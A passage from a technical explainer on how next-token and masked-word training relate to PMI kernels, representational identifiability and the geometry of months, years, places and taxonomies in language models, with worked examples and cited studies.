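where b(c) is the logarithm of the denominator and doesn't depend on v. The true probability P(v | c) is the token's overall frequency P(v) multiplied by the ratio to chance of c and v, so

h(c) · w_v = PMI(c, v) + log P(v) + b(c)

This matches the earlier formula for InfoNCE with negatives from another distribution. The denominator includes every token once, however common it is, which has the same effect as drawing negatives uniformly from the vocabulary.

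Suppose each word in a text names an event in the four-event world and depends only on the word before it. After "wave", the next word is "wave" with probability 0.52, "gull" with 0.32, and "snow" or "skier" with 0.08 each. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.654, −1.139 and −2.526. Every word has a frequency of 1/4, so subtracting log(1/4) = −1.386 gives the familiar PMI values of 0.732, 0.247 and −1.139.

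### How this table differs from the PMI kernel

Real words have very different frequencies, so the term log P(v) can outweigh differences in PMI. In the newswire corpus of Church and Hanks, "nurses" had a PMI of about 6.0 nats with "doctors", after correcting for the size of the window. "Nurses" made up only 16 of every million words, which gives it a log frequency of −11.0. Adding the two gives a next-token score of about −5.0. A word that made up 1% of the corpus and had no connection to "doctors" would score higher, at −4.6.

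The table also relates contexts to tokens, whereas the PMI kernel relates events of the same kind. To compare a language model with a vision model, researchers need the similarity between two captions, but the loss contains no inner product of two contexts. Word2vec has the same problem, since its loss multiplies word vectors only with context vectors. Many language models use the same vectors for input and output tokens, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the network still computes the context vector h(c) separately.

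Finally, next-token prediction has a richer target than the PMI kernel, because its context is a whole sequence, while the kernel pairs single events and ignores their order. The two coin-flip worlds in the earlier example had the same PMI kernel, but in one of them the last two flips predicted the next one 90% of the time. A next-token model trained on that world has to learn this rule to reach its lowest loss.

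The formula also covers only the last vector before the prediction. The standard benchmark averages a model's hidden vectors over a caption and, as Balestriero and LeCun describe, reports the score for the best-matching pair of layers, so even a complete theory of h(c) would not directly predict that score.

### Splitting a prediction into PMI terms

We can write the log-probability of a token as its log frequency plus a series of PMI terms. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, derive this from conditional PMI, which measures how much two things depend on each other when a third is already known:

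PMI(x; y | z) = log P(x | y, z) − log P(x | z)

Each term is the change in the log-probability of x when we add y to the context. If we start with no context and add earlier tokens one at a time, from the most recent to the oldest, the changes add up to

log P(x_t | all earlier tokens) = log P(x_t) + PMI(x_t; x_(t−1)) + PMI(x_t; x_(t−2) | x_(t−1)) + …

The formula is exact for any distribution. In the four-event text, the log-probability of "gull" after "wave" is −1.386 + 0.247 = −1.139, and all later terms are zero because older words don't change the probability. In the coin world with a rule, the log frequency of the more likely side is −0.693, and its ordinary PMI with the previous flip is zero. The flip before that adds log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588, which brings the total to −0.105, or log 0.9. Ordinary PMI therefore accounts for all of the structure in the first example and none of it in the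 second.

Wang and colleagues tested how easily these quantities can be read from two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They fitted a linear function from each model's internal activations to each quantity, which they computed from Wikipedia text. The table gives the share of the variation that the best layer explained for word combinations not used in the fitting:

| Quantity | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
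|---|---|---|
| Log frequency of a token | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Log-probability given the previous token | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| PMI with the previous token | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Log-probability given the previous two tokens | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| PMI with the token two back, given the previous one | 0.157 | 0.179 |

PMI is harder to read from activations than the log-probability that contains it, probably in part because word frequency explains much of the log-probability. The last row may exaggerate the difficulty because it includes sequences that occurred only twice, for which the standard error of PMI is around 0.7 nats by the earlier rule of thumb. Even if a linear function of an activation recovers PMI, the inner products of activations may not equal it.

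Models also learn word frequencies first during training. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 of 143,000, and Pythia-1B's at step 128. Both then moved away from those frequencies as they learned to use context.

### Equal predictions with different kernels

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder et al., 2020) showed that, for a large family of language models, two models that make identical predictions have the same context vectors up to an invertible linear map. This map can stretch and skew the space as well as rotate it, so the two models can still have different kernels.

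The proof is short. Choose a reference token u. In any model of this form,

h(c) · (w_v − w_u) = log [ p(v | c) / p(u | c) ]

The right-hand side depends only on the predictions, so it is the same for both models. With M dimensions, we choose M tokens v whose differences w_v − w_u are linearly independent. For each context c, this gives M equations, Lᵀh(c) = L′ᵀh′(c), where the columns of L and L′ are the two models' differences. Then h(c) = A h′(c), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ. The differences between token vectors change by the inverse transpose of A.

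Suitable tokens exist if the model's vectors span the whole space, a requirement called the diversity condition. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is easy to satisfy, since GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens far outnumber its dimensions. The model family also includes BERT and some image classifiers.

An invertible linear map can change which contexts are near each other. In the four-event world, let the context "wave" and the token "wave" both have the vector (0.90, 0.49, 0), and use the earlier three-dimensional vectors for the other events in the same way. Then divide the first coordinate of every context vector by four and multiply the first coordinate of every token vector by four. The scores and predictions stay the same, but the nearest context to "wave" changes from "gull" to "snow" or "skier".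 The distance from "wave" to "snow" falls from 1.93 to 0.83, while the distance to "gull" stays at 0.99.

The next-token loss therefore doesn't determine the mutual nearest-neighbor score either. The two versions above would count as identical if we compared models only up to an invertible linear map. That would be a reasonable standard for language models tested on far more contexts than they have dimensions, but the PMI argument depends on a different one.

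The theorem also can't explain why a language model and a vision model agree. It applies to two models that have the same number of dimensions and predict the same tokens from the same inputs. Vision models such as DINOv2 don't meet these conditions because they learn from a different task. An image model could meet them by predicting relabeled tokens if images were simply texts under other names, as in the relabeling argument.

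### Nearly equal predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations. They measured the difference in predictions by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct.

For example, one model could have five tokens at equal angles around a circle, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with output vectors of length 20. Each context vector has length 1 and points at its next token. A second model is identical except that the order is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Both models give the correct token a probability of 0.999998, and their KL divergence is only 0.00004 nats. But tokens that are neighbors in one model are far apart in the other, and no linear map turns all of the first model's context vectors into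 the second's. If the five tokens are equally common, even the best-fitting linear map explains none of the variation in the second model's context vectors.

The models disagree only about which wrong tokens are most likely, and those tokens hardly affect the loss. Making the output vectors longer brings the KL divergence as close to zero as we like without changing the context vectors. Nielsen and colleagues also found a similar problem in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which performed about equally well even though some had substantially different representations.

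Language leaves less room for this than a task with one correct answer, because several tokens are often plausible and the model has to get all their probabilities right. However, in most contexts nearly all of the vocabulary has a probability close to zero, and the loss only weakly constrains the scores of those tokens.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that two models' context vectors are close to linearly related if the models meet a stricter condition, a small logit distance. Logits are the scores h(c) · w_v before conversion to probabilities. The logit distance is the root-mean-square distance between the two models' lists of logits, after subtracting each context's average. The guarantee is weak if the logits barely vary in some direction. In the circle example, four of the five logits for each context differ by 22,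 so the logit distance is large.

Training minimizes the KL divergence from the true distribution, so we would like to know whether a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ, where τ is below 1/3, then

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't be greater than 1/50,000. Even at that value, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a squared logit distance of about 234,000. Nielsen and colleagues accept that the bound is too weak to be useful in practice, and show that its dependence on τ can hardly be improved for a closely related measure.

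They also trained small "student" models to imitate a larger "teacher". Students that matched the teacher's logits preserved more of its linear structure than students that minimized KL divergence. This suggests that low loss alone doesn't explain the agreement between language models, and that architecture and training must contribute. This is consistent with the earlier paper's experiments on artificial data, in which wider networks had more similar representations, and with Roeder and colleagues' finding that larger models and datasets brought representations closer to being linearly related.

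### What the vectors reflect instead

The loss doesn't determine the kernel, but it constrains the vectors. Given the output vectors, h(c) depends only on the next-token probabilities. Contexts with the same probabilities must therefore have the same vector, even if they describe different scenes. For example, "a gull lands on the" and "a wave breaks on the" might both lead to "beach" or "shore". "A gull lands" and "a gull lands on the" describe one scene but have different next-token probabilities, so their vectors should differ.

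Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect context vectors to the concepts behind a text, such as its topic or sentiment. They prove that, under certain conditions, the context vector is approximately

h(c) ≈ A [log P(concept i | c)] + b

where the brackets contain one entry for every possible combination of concepts. The log-probability of a concept given the context is their PMI plus the concept's log frequency, and b can absorb the log frequency. So h(c) is approximately a linear function of a whole list of PMI values. This doesn't produce a PMI kernel, because A can be almost any matrix, including one that makes some concepts count for much more than others.

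Their theorem relaxes Huh and colleagues' assumption of bijective observations by allowing several concepts to produce the same text. It does not remove the assumption completely, because the approximation becomes accurate only as the context and next token together come close to revealing the concepts.

For tokens, Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, relates the distance between two output vectors to the difference between the contexts in which the tokens appear. The squared Hellinger distance between tokens v and u is

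H² = 1 − sum over contexts c of √( P(c | v) P(c | u) )

It is 0 when the tokens appear in the same contexts equally often and 1 when they share no contexts. In the four-event world, it is 0.024 between "wave" and "gull" and 0.272 between "wave" and "snow".

This can differ sharply from PMI. In the swapped world, where partners alternate like tick and tock, the PMI of the wave and the gull rises from 0.247 to 0.732, but their Hellinger distance doesn't change. The spellings "gray" and "grey" appear in much the same contexts, but they probably have a low PMI with each other because most writers stick to one.

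Wang proves upper and lower bounds on the Hellinger distance in terms of the embedding distance. The bounds have an error term of √(ε/p), where ε is the model's prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer token. Since the Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, the bounds are useful only if p is greater than ε. An error of 0.01 nats would exclude every word that makes up less than 1% of a text. The relation may hold more widely than the proof guarantees. In a simulation with 16 groups of tokens, the rank correlation between the two distances was 0.79.

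In *Probability Signature*, Yao and Xu (2025) reach a related conclusion by following how training changes the vectors of input tokens. In their equations, a token's vector depends on two distributions, one over the tokens that follow it and one over the tokens that share its context. They tested this on small arithmetic problems, varying one distribution while holding the other fixed. When either distribution shifted steadily from one number to the next, the model learned vectors in numerical order. They also trained a model with the Qwen2.5 architecture on ordinary text and found that the distributions predicted its strongest similarities between tokens. As with the color words of Abdou and colleagues, this result concerns whole distributions, not the PMI between two tokens.

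### Next-token prediction as a JEPA with bad views

Balestriero and LeCun present next-token prediction as a JEPA with bad views, but they prove only part of this. Their Proposition 4 starts by splitting the loss for a context c and its next token y into two terms:

loss = −h(c) · w_y + log [sum of e^(h(c) · w_v) over all tokens v]

The first term pulls the context's vector toward the vector of the next token. The second penalizes high scores across the whole vocabulary, which discourages the model from giving everything the same embedding. These terms play the same roles as the two in a JEPA's loss. Here, the positive pair is a context and the token that follows it.

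| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The loss has the two-term form of a JEPA | Proved from the definition of the loss |
| The best scores are log P(v \| c) + b(c), so h(c) is fixed at best up to an invertible linear map | Proved, if every token has positive probability and there are enough dimensions |
| The model uses some of its dimensions for the author's wording and style | Heuristic |
| Contexts with the same next token act as positive pairs | Heuristic |

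A text's beginning and continuation share wording and style, just as two crops of a photograph share its lighting. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem about nuisance would therefore predict poor alignment with images. But the theorem assumes one encoder for both members of a pair, and a next-token model treats contexts and tokens differently, so poor alignment is still a prediction to test.

The last claim is about indirect links between contexts. Two contexts that lead to "beach" are both pulled toward the same token vector, so they end up close together. Balestriero and LeCun consider these links very weak, since one word rarely identifies a scene, and common words such as "the" connect contexts that have nothing else in common. Linking all the descriptions of one scene this way would take many captions, which could explain why language models need so much data to align with vision models.

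The two-term form can't explain the poor alignment by itself, because the InfoNCE loss is also the negative score of the correct candidate plus the logarithm of a sum over all candidates. The case against next-token prediction therefore rests on the heuristic claims and on experiments.

Besides the lower alignment scores reported earlier, one experiment measured the text kernel without any images. For each of 5,000 Flickr captions, Balestriero and LeCun checked whether the nearest other caption described the same photograph:

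| Method | Nearest caption describes the same photograph |
|---|---|
| JEPA, different captions of one photograph | 60.6% |
| Weighted word overlap, with no training | 44.2% |
| JEPA, masked spans of one caption | 38.1% |
| Next-word prediction | 33.1% |
| Untrained network | 17.8% |

The next-word model did worse than simple word overlap, so its kernel was not organized mainly by scene. Overfitting explains some of the weakness, since the model's loss on new captions was lowest around epoch 29 and Balestriero and LeCun used the model from epoch 200, the end of training. But stopping early raised its success at finding an image's caption only from 11.8% to 13.4%, while the good-view JEPA reached 24.6%.

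### Masked words

Masked-word models such as BERT use context from both sides of a hidden token. The derivation is otherwise the same, so their best score is

h(c) · w_v = PMI(c, v) + log P(v) + b(c)

where c is now all the visible text. If only one other token a is visible, the PMI term is simply the PMI of v and a at that distance. With two visible tokens, a and b, it also becomes a sum of ordinary PMI values if a and b are independent given the hidden token:

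PMI(v; a, b) = PMI(v, a) + PMI(v, b) − PMI(a, b)

The last term is the same for every candidate v, so we can include it in b(c). With more visible tokens, the score is still a sum over all of them if they are independent given the hidden one.

This condition holds in the four-event text, where each event depends only on the one before. If one word is hidden between "wave" and "gull", the PMI values for "wave" as the hidden word add up to 0.732 + 0.247 = 0.979, and "gull" has the same total. "Snow" and "skier" each have a total of −2.278. Converting these totals into probabilities gives 0.481 for each beach event and 0.019 for each ski event, which exactly matches the true probabilities.

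It fails in the coin world with a rule, where every pairwise PMI is zero but the flips on either side of a hidden flip predict it correctly 90% of the time. Ordinary language has many cases where words combine in this way. In "the coffee is not ___", for example, the effect of "coffee" on the missing word depends on whether "not" is there.

In *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021) used pretrained language models to estimate the PMI of two words within a particular sentence. They connected the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total PMI, then compared these trees with the grammatical links that linguists had marked. At most about half of the links matched, which was better than with ordinary PMI but about the same as linking each word to the next. The estimates also differed markedly between models, which we would not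 expect if the models had all learned the same values. These models were much weaker than current ones, so newer models might agree more closely.

Kong, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) connect these models to contrastive learning in another way in *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning*. They show that word2vec's skip-gram, BERT and a related model called XLNet all maximize a lower bound on the mutual information between parts of a text. This shared framework doesn't give the models the same kernel. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of a representation, even a nonlinear one. They argue that the success of such methods depends strongly on the architecture and the form of the score.

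### Computing PMI without a PMI kernel

A good language model does let us calculate PMI, whatever its embeddings look like. For two pieces of text x and y, we subtract the log-probability of y alone from its log-probability after x:

PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

*Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a conditional version of this difference to choose tokens when generating text. It compares a prediction from the full context with one made without the most recent part. The difference favors tokens that the recent text makes more likely over tokens that are common everywhere.

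Getting the correct PMI from a language model's probabilities is not evidence that the model has a PMI kernel. A lookup table of probabilities would also give the correct PMI for every pair, and it has no embeddings. To test a language model for a PMI kernel, we could compute the PMI of many pairs of captions from its probabilities and compare the values with the inner products of its caption embeddings. The test would have to account for the order of the captions, because "x, then y" may be more natural than "y, then x", while the inner product is the same in either order.

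Baade, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization*, instead train embeddings to have this property. They hide different parts of an image to make two views, x and y, and use a generative model to estimate their PMI. A separate encoder R then learns to minimize

( ⟨R(x), R(y)⟩ − PMI(x, y) )²

They contrast this with Huh and colleagues' suggestion that PMI structure emerges as networks grow, and cite Koepke and colleagues' measurements as evidence against it.

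Their generative model is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The PMI estimate comes from how much more accurately it restores y when it can also see x. Estimating this for a large part of an image is expensive, so they reveal y in pieces. For each new piece, the encoder learns only the additional PMI:

⟨R(x), R(y with the new piece) − R(y)⟩ = PMI(x; new piece | y)

By the chain rule, these additions sum to the full PMI. PMI also needs a constant added before it can be a table of inner products. Unlike the simpler loss, training only on differences allows this constant.

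In practice, Baade and colleagues target a modified PMI that gives more weight to information that survives heavy noise, such as the overall layout, because fine detail accounts for most of the ordinary PMI between parts of an image. The two views come from the same image and share its lighting and camera angle, so an ideal encoder would represent those too.

The resulting embeddings worked well for image generation. Extrapolating from smaller ImageNet runs, Baade and colleagues estimate that their method needs about a seventh of DINOv2's computation to produce equally useful embeddings for this purpose. So a PMI-like kernel can be a practical training target, but they had to add a second network and a separate loss to get one from a generative model.

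## Calendar, map and taxonomy geometry in language models

Pairwise co-occurrence could still influence a model's representations, even though next-token training doesn't force them to have a PMI kernel. Words for times and places are a good test, because co-occurrence alone predicts the shape their vectors should form. Language models arrange the months roughly in a circle and historical years along a curve. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada and colleagues derive both shapes from the assumption that how often two such words occur together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are in time or space.

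### Twelve months in a circle

The derivation uses M*, the bounded approximation to PMI that word2vec-like models follow. Suppose that M* for two months depends only on the number of months between them, so January and February have the same entry as November and December. Let C(d) be the entry for months that are d apart. Here are some invented values that roughly halve with each month:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
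|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(d) | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.251 | 0.127 | 0.066 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

To find the embedding, we need the patterns that keep their shape when we multiply them by the table. Let month m have the value cos(30m°), which completes one cycle per year. Multiplying by the table replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all the months' values. The months d before and d after month m have the same weight, and together they contribute

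C(d) [cos(30(m − d)°) + cos(30(m + d)°)] = 2 C(d) cos(30d°) cos(30m°)

Every contribution is a multiple of cos(30m°), so only the size of the pattern changes. The same is true of sin(30m°), and of sines and cosines with k cycles per year. Their eigenvalue is

λ_k = C(0) + 2 [C(1) cos(30k°) + … + C(5) cos(150k°)] + C(6) cos(180k°)

With the values above, this gives 1.95 for one cycle per year, 1.00 for two and 0.60 for three. The sine and cosine with one cycle per year are therefore the embedding's two strongest coordinates, and they place the months 30° apart on a circle, with January opposite July. The next two coordinates form a smaller circle on which consecutive months are 60° apart and January coincides with July. A three-dimensional plot shows the large circle bent by the smaller one into a saddle shape, like a Pringle.

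In 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that M* for pairs of months depends mainly on the interval between them. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit on a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average for each interval explained 87% of the variation among individual pairs of months. The months' positions on the first two circles had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted positions, compared with 0.35 for shuffled labels.

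Both groups computed these word vectors by factorizing M* rather than running word2vec, so the agreement confirms that the statistics have the assumed symmetry but doesn't test trained networks. Karkada and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and took its internal vector for the last token. The months again formed a circle with the predicted ripple, though they judged the match by eye. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a similar ripple in autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct their input, so the shape doesn't depend on predicting the next token.

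Storan and colleagues also studied ChordBERT, a small network that learns from chord sequences by predicting hidden chords. Its vectors for the 24 major and minor chords had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted arrangement, which follows the circle of fifths. However, they derived this prediction from the network's own inner products, so the comparison tests the symmetry of the vectors but not whether they match co-occurrence.

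"May" doesn't fit the circle of months in the Wikipedia embeddings because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when choosing the axes. In Gemma, "May" on its own was out of place in every layer, but it moved toward the circle when the prompt made clear it was a month. A model with one fixed vector per word can't use context in this way.

### Years, states and stars

Years don't wrap around, so their patterns are sines and cosines that don't have to complete a whole number of cycles. The strongest pattern separates early years from late ones, and the second separates both ends of the period from the middle. Plotting the two against each other gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found such curves for the years 1700 to 2020 in both the Wikipedia embeddings and Gemma.

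The results departed from the prediction in two ways. The curve for Wikipedia has kinks at the world wars, which many articles discuss. Gemma processes each digit as a separate token, and its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar even though the years are a century apart.

The weaker patterns help explain why researchers can read dates and locations from a model's vectors with a linear function. Karkada and colleagues prove that when the best such function uses the r strongest patterns, its squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r for cyclic concepts and 1/√r for positions on a two-dimensional map. The Wikipedia embeddings for 1900 to 2020 followed the predicted rate, although years aren't cyclic.

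For places, they used the 48 contiguous US states. They calculated the patterns numerically because the states are unevenly spaced, using a table of values that depended only on distance. The strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, and similar ones appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a model that produces one vector for a whole text. But they excluded Gemma 2 2B's strongest pattern, which mainly distinguished states whose names have two tokens, such as New York. Their distance table gave each state a value of 10 with itself, while M* can't exceed 2, so the comparison covers the patterns' shapes but not their absolute strength.

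Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) found in *Sky sphere representation in language models* that language models arrange stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues compared the vectors of 188 such objects in Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) with their true positions in the sky. The average cosine similarity was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

Co-occurrence in general text can't explain this result. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample, the correlation between M* and closeness in the sky was only 0.01. Storan and colleagues then searched 24 astronomy books and found four observing guides with correlations between 0.22 and 0.45. Vectors computed from these guides had a cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true positions, and simulations suggested that 32 to 64 times as much such text would be enough to match Mistral. Text like these guides may be a source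 of the sphere, but Mistral may also have learned the coordinates from star catalogs. The prompts asked about closeness in the sky, which could have led it to use those coordinates.

### Removing the months' own co-occurrences

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from how often months occur together. They set every month–month entry of M* to zero, as if months occurred together exactly as often as by chance, and left the months' entries with all other words unchanged. They describe this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they edited the table, not the text. In 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months other than May still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products were close to the original entries of M* rather than to zero.

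The explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year, t, as a hidden variable that affects how often each word appears:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is the word's own season, and g is highest at that season and averages zero over the year. If two words depend on each other only through the season, their ratio to chance is

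1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)

where K is the average of g(t − tᵢ) g(t − tⱼ) over the year. Suppose that each word's frequency follows a cosine and is 80% above its average in season and 80% below it half a year later. Two words with the same season then have a ratio of 1.32 and a PMI of 0.28. Words from opposite seasons have a ratio of 0.68 and a PMI of −0.39.

A month's position on the circle is a weighted sum over all the seasonal words. If there are 1,200 such words, spread evenly over the year, the months supply only 12 of the terms, so setting their entries to zero removes about 1% of the sum. Korchinski and colleagues had given a similar explanation for why analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" still hold when the word pairs involved no longer co-occur.

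Karkada and colleagues tested this account with a much smaller table containing the 12 months and 10 seasonal words. The months again formed a circle without the month–month entries. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months were no longer in order.

This result counts against a strict form of the PMI claim, in which every kernel entry equals the PMI of that pair. The products of word and context vectors would reproduce the zeros in the edited table if the embedding had unlimited dimensions. With only 1,000, it instead follows the broad seasonal pattern and gives the months similarities that their own co-occurrences no longer support.

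It also suggests that convergence could be more robust than the PMI argument implies. Two collections of text might differ in how often particular word pairs occur and still produce nearly the same geometry. Reporting bias would then matter less when it affects only a few pairs, such as "yellow" and "banana", though the experiment did not test this.

### Taxonomies

Some relations between words form a tree, such as owl, bird, animal and organism. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, apply the same approach to WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones. They found that M* falls on average with the number of links d between two words, roughly as

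1.967 e^(−1.235d)

A word's entry with itself is therefore 1.97, with its parent 0.57 and with its sibling 0.17. Consider a small tree in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". Its four strongest patterns are:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All words with the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plants against animals | 2.71 |
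| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |

The patterns follow the branches because swapping two matching branches leaves every distance in the tree unchanged. If the plant words have positive values and the animal words have matching negative ones, their effects on "organism" cancel. Nava and Wyart prove that a larger subtree's leading split is always at least as strong as a smaller one's, so the embedding separates broad categories before narrow ones.

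They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 root words. For each tree, they measured the overlap between the k strongest predicted patterns and the k strongest patterns in the vectors. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated patterns have an expected score of k/15. The overlap was substantially above shuffled baselines for both the word embeddings and the output vectors of Gemma 2B. For the output vectors, it was also above a stricter control that shuffled words only within each tree.

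The alignment was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B. This matters for the PMI argument because comparisons with vision models use internal vectors, not output vectors. But Nava and Wyart prompted these models with single words and tested only one layer in each, so other prompts or layers might show stronger alignment.

Earlier work found that the difference between a model's "bird" and "animal" vectors is nearly perpendicular to its "animal" vector. One explanation is that this lets the model change which animal it represents without changing whether it represents an animal. Nava and Wyart found nearly the same angles in vectors computed from their distance formula, without any language model. The angles are therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies, although they don't rule one out.

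### Other kernels with the same shape

We can't tell from these shapes whether a model's kernel equals PMI. The derivation of the circle requires only that the table's entries depend on the interval between months, which is true of M*, PMI and the ratio to chance. The choice among these three affects only the sizes of the circles. In the invented example, the first circle is 1.40 times as wide as the second for M*, 1.37 times for PMI and 1.24 times for the ratio to chance.

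The measurements are probably not precise enough to detect such differences. Karkada and colleagues predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the patterns fairly well, but usually not their absolute size. One reason is that M* for Wikipedia has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. When word and context vectors share the strengths of the patterns equally, the eigenvalues of the word vectors' inner products are the absolute values of those of M*. They fitted their formula to M* itself because it is simpler to calculate.

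The tests also cover only a small part of the kernel. The 12 months form 66 of the about 312 million word pairs in the 25,000-word vocabulary. Storan and colleagues chose months, chords and stars because their statistics have a clear symmetry, and they acknowledge that many word families will lack one. A model could reproduce all of these shapes and still differ from PMI on most pairs.

A circle of points does not show that a model represents the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) studied the circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved an early-layer vector around the circle in equal steps, the model's behavior changed little near each weekday and rapidly between them. Stating a time of day moved Llama's vector by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. However, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues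 (2026) changed a model's behavior by moving smoothly between weekdays in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. The layer may matter, since *Spokes, not a Ring* also reports smoother changes near the output. Both results are compatible with the co-occurrence account, which predicts only the positions of the seven weekdays.
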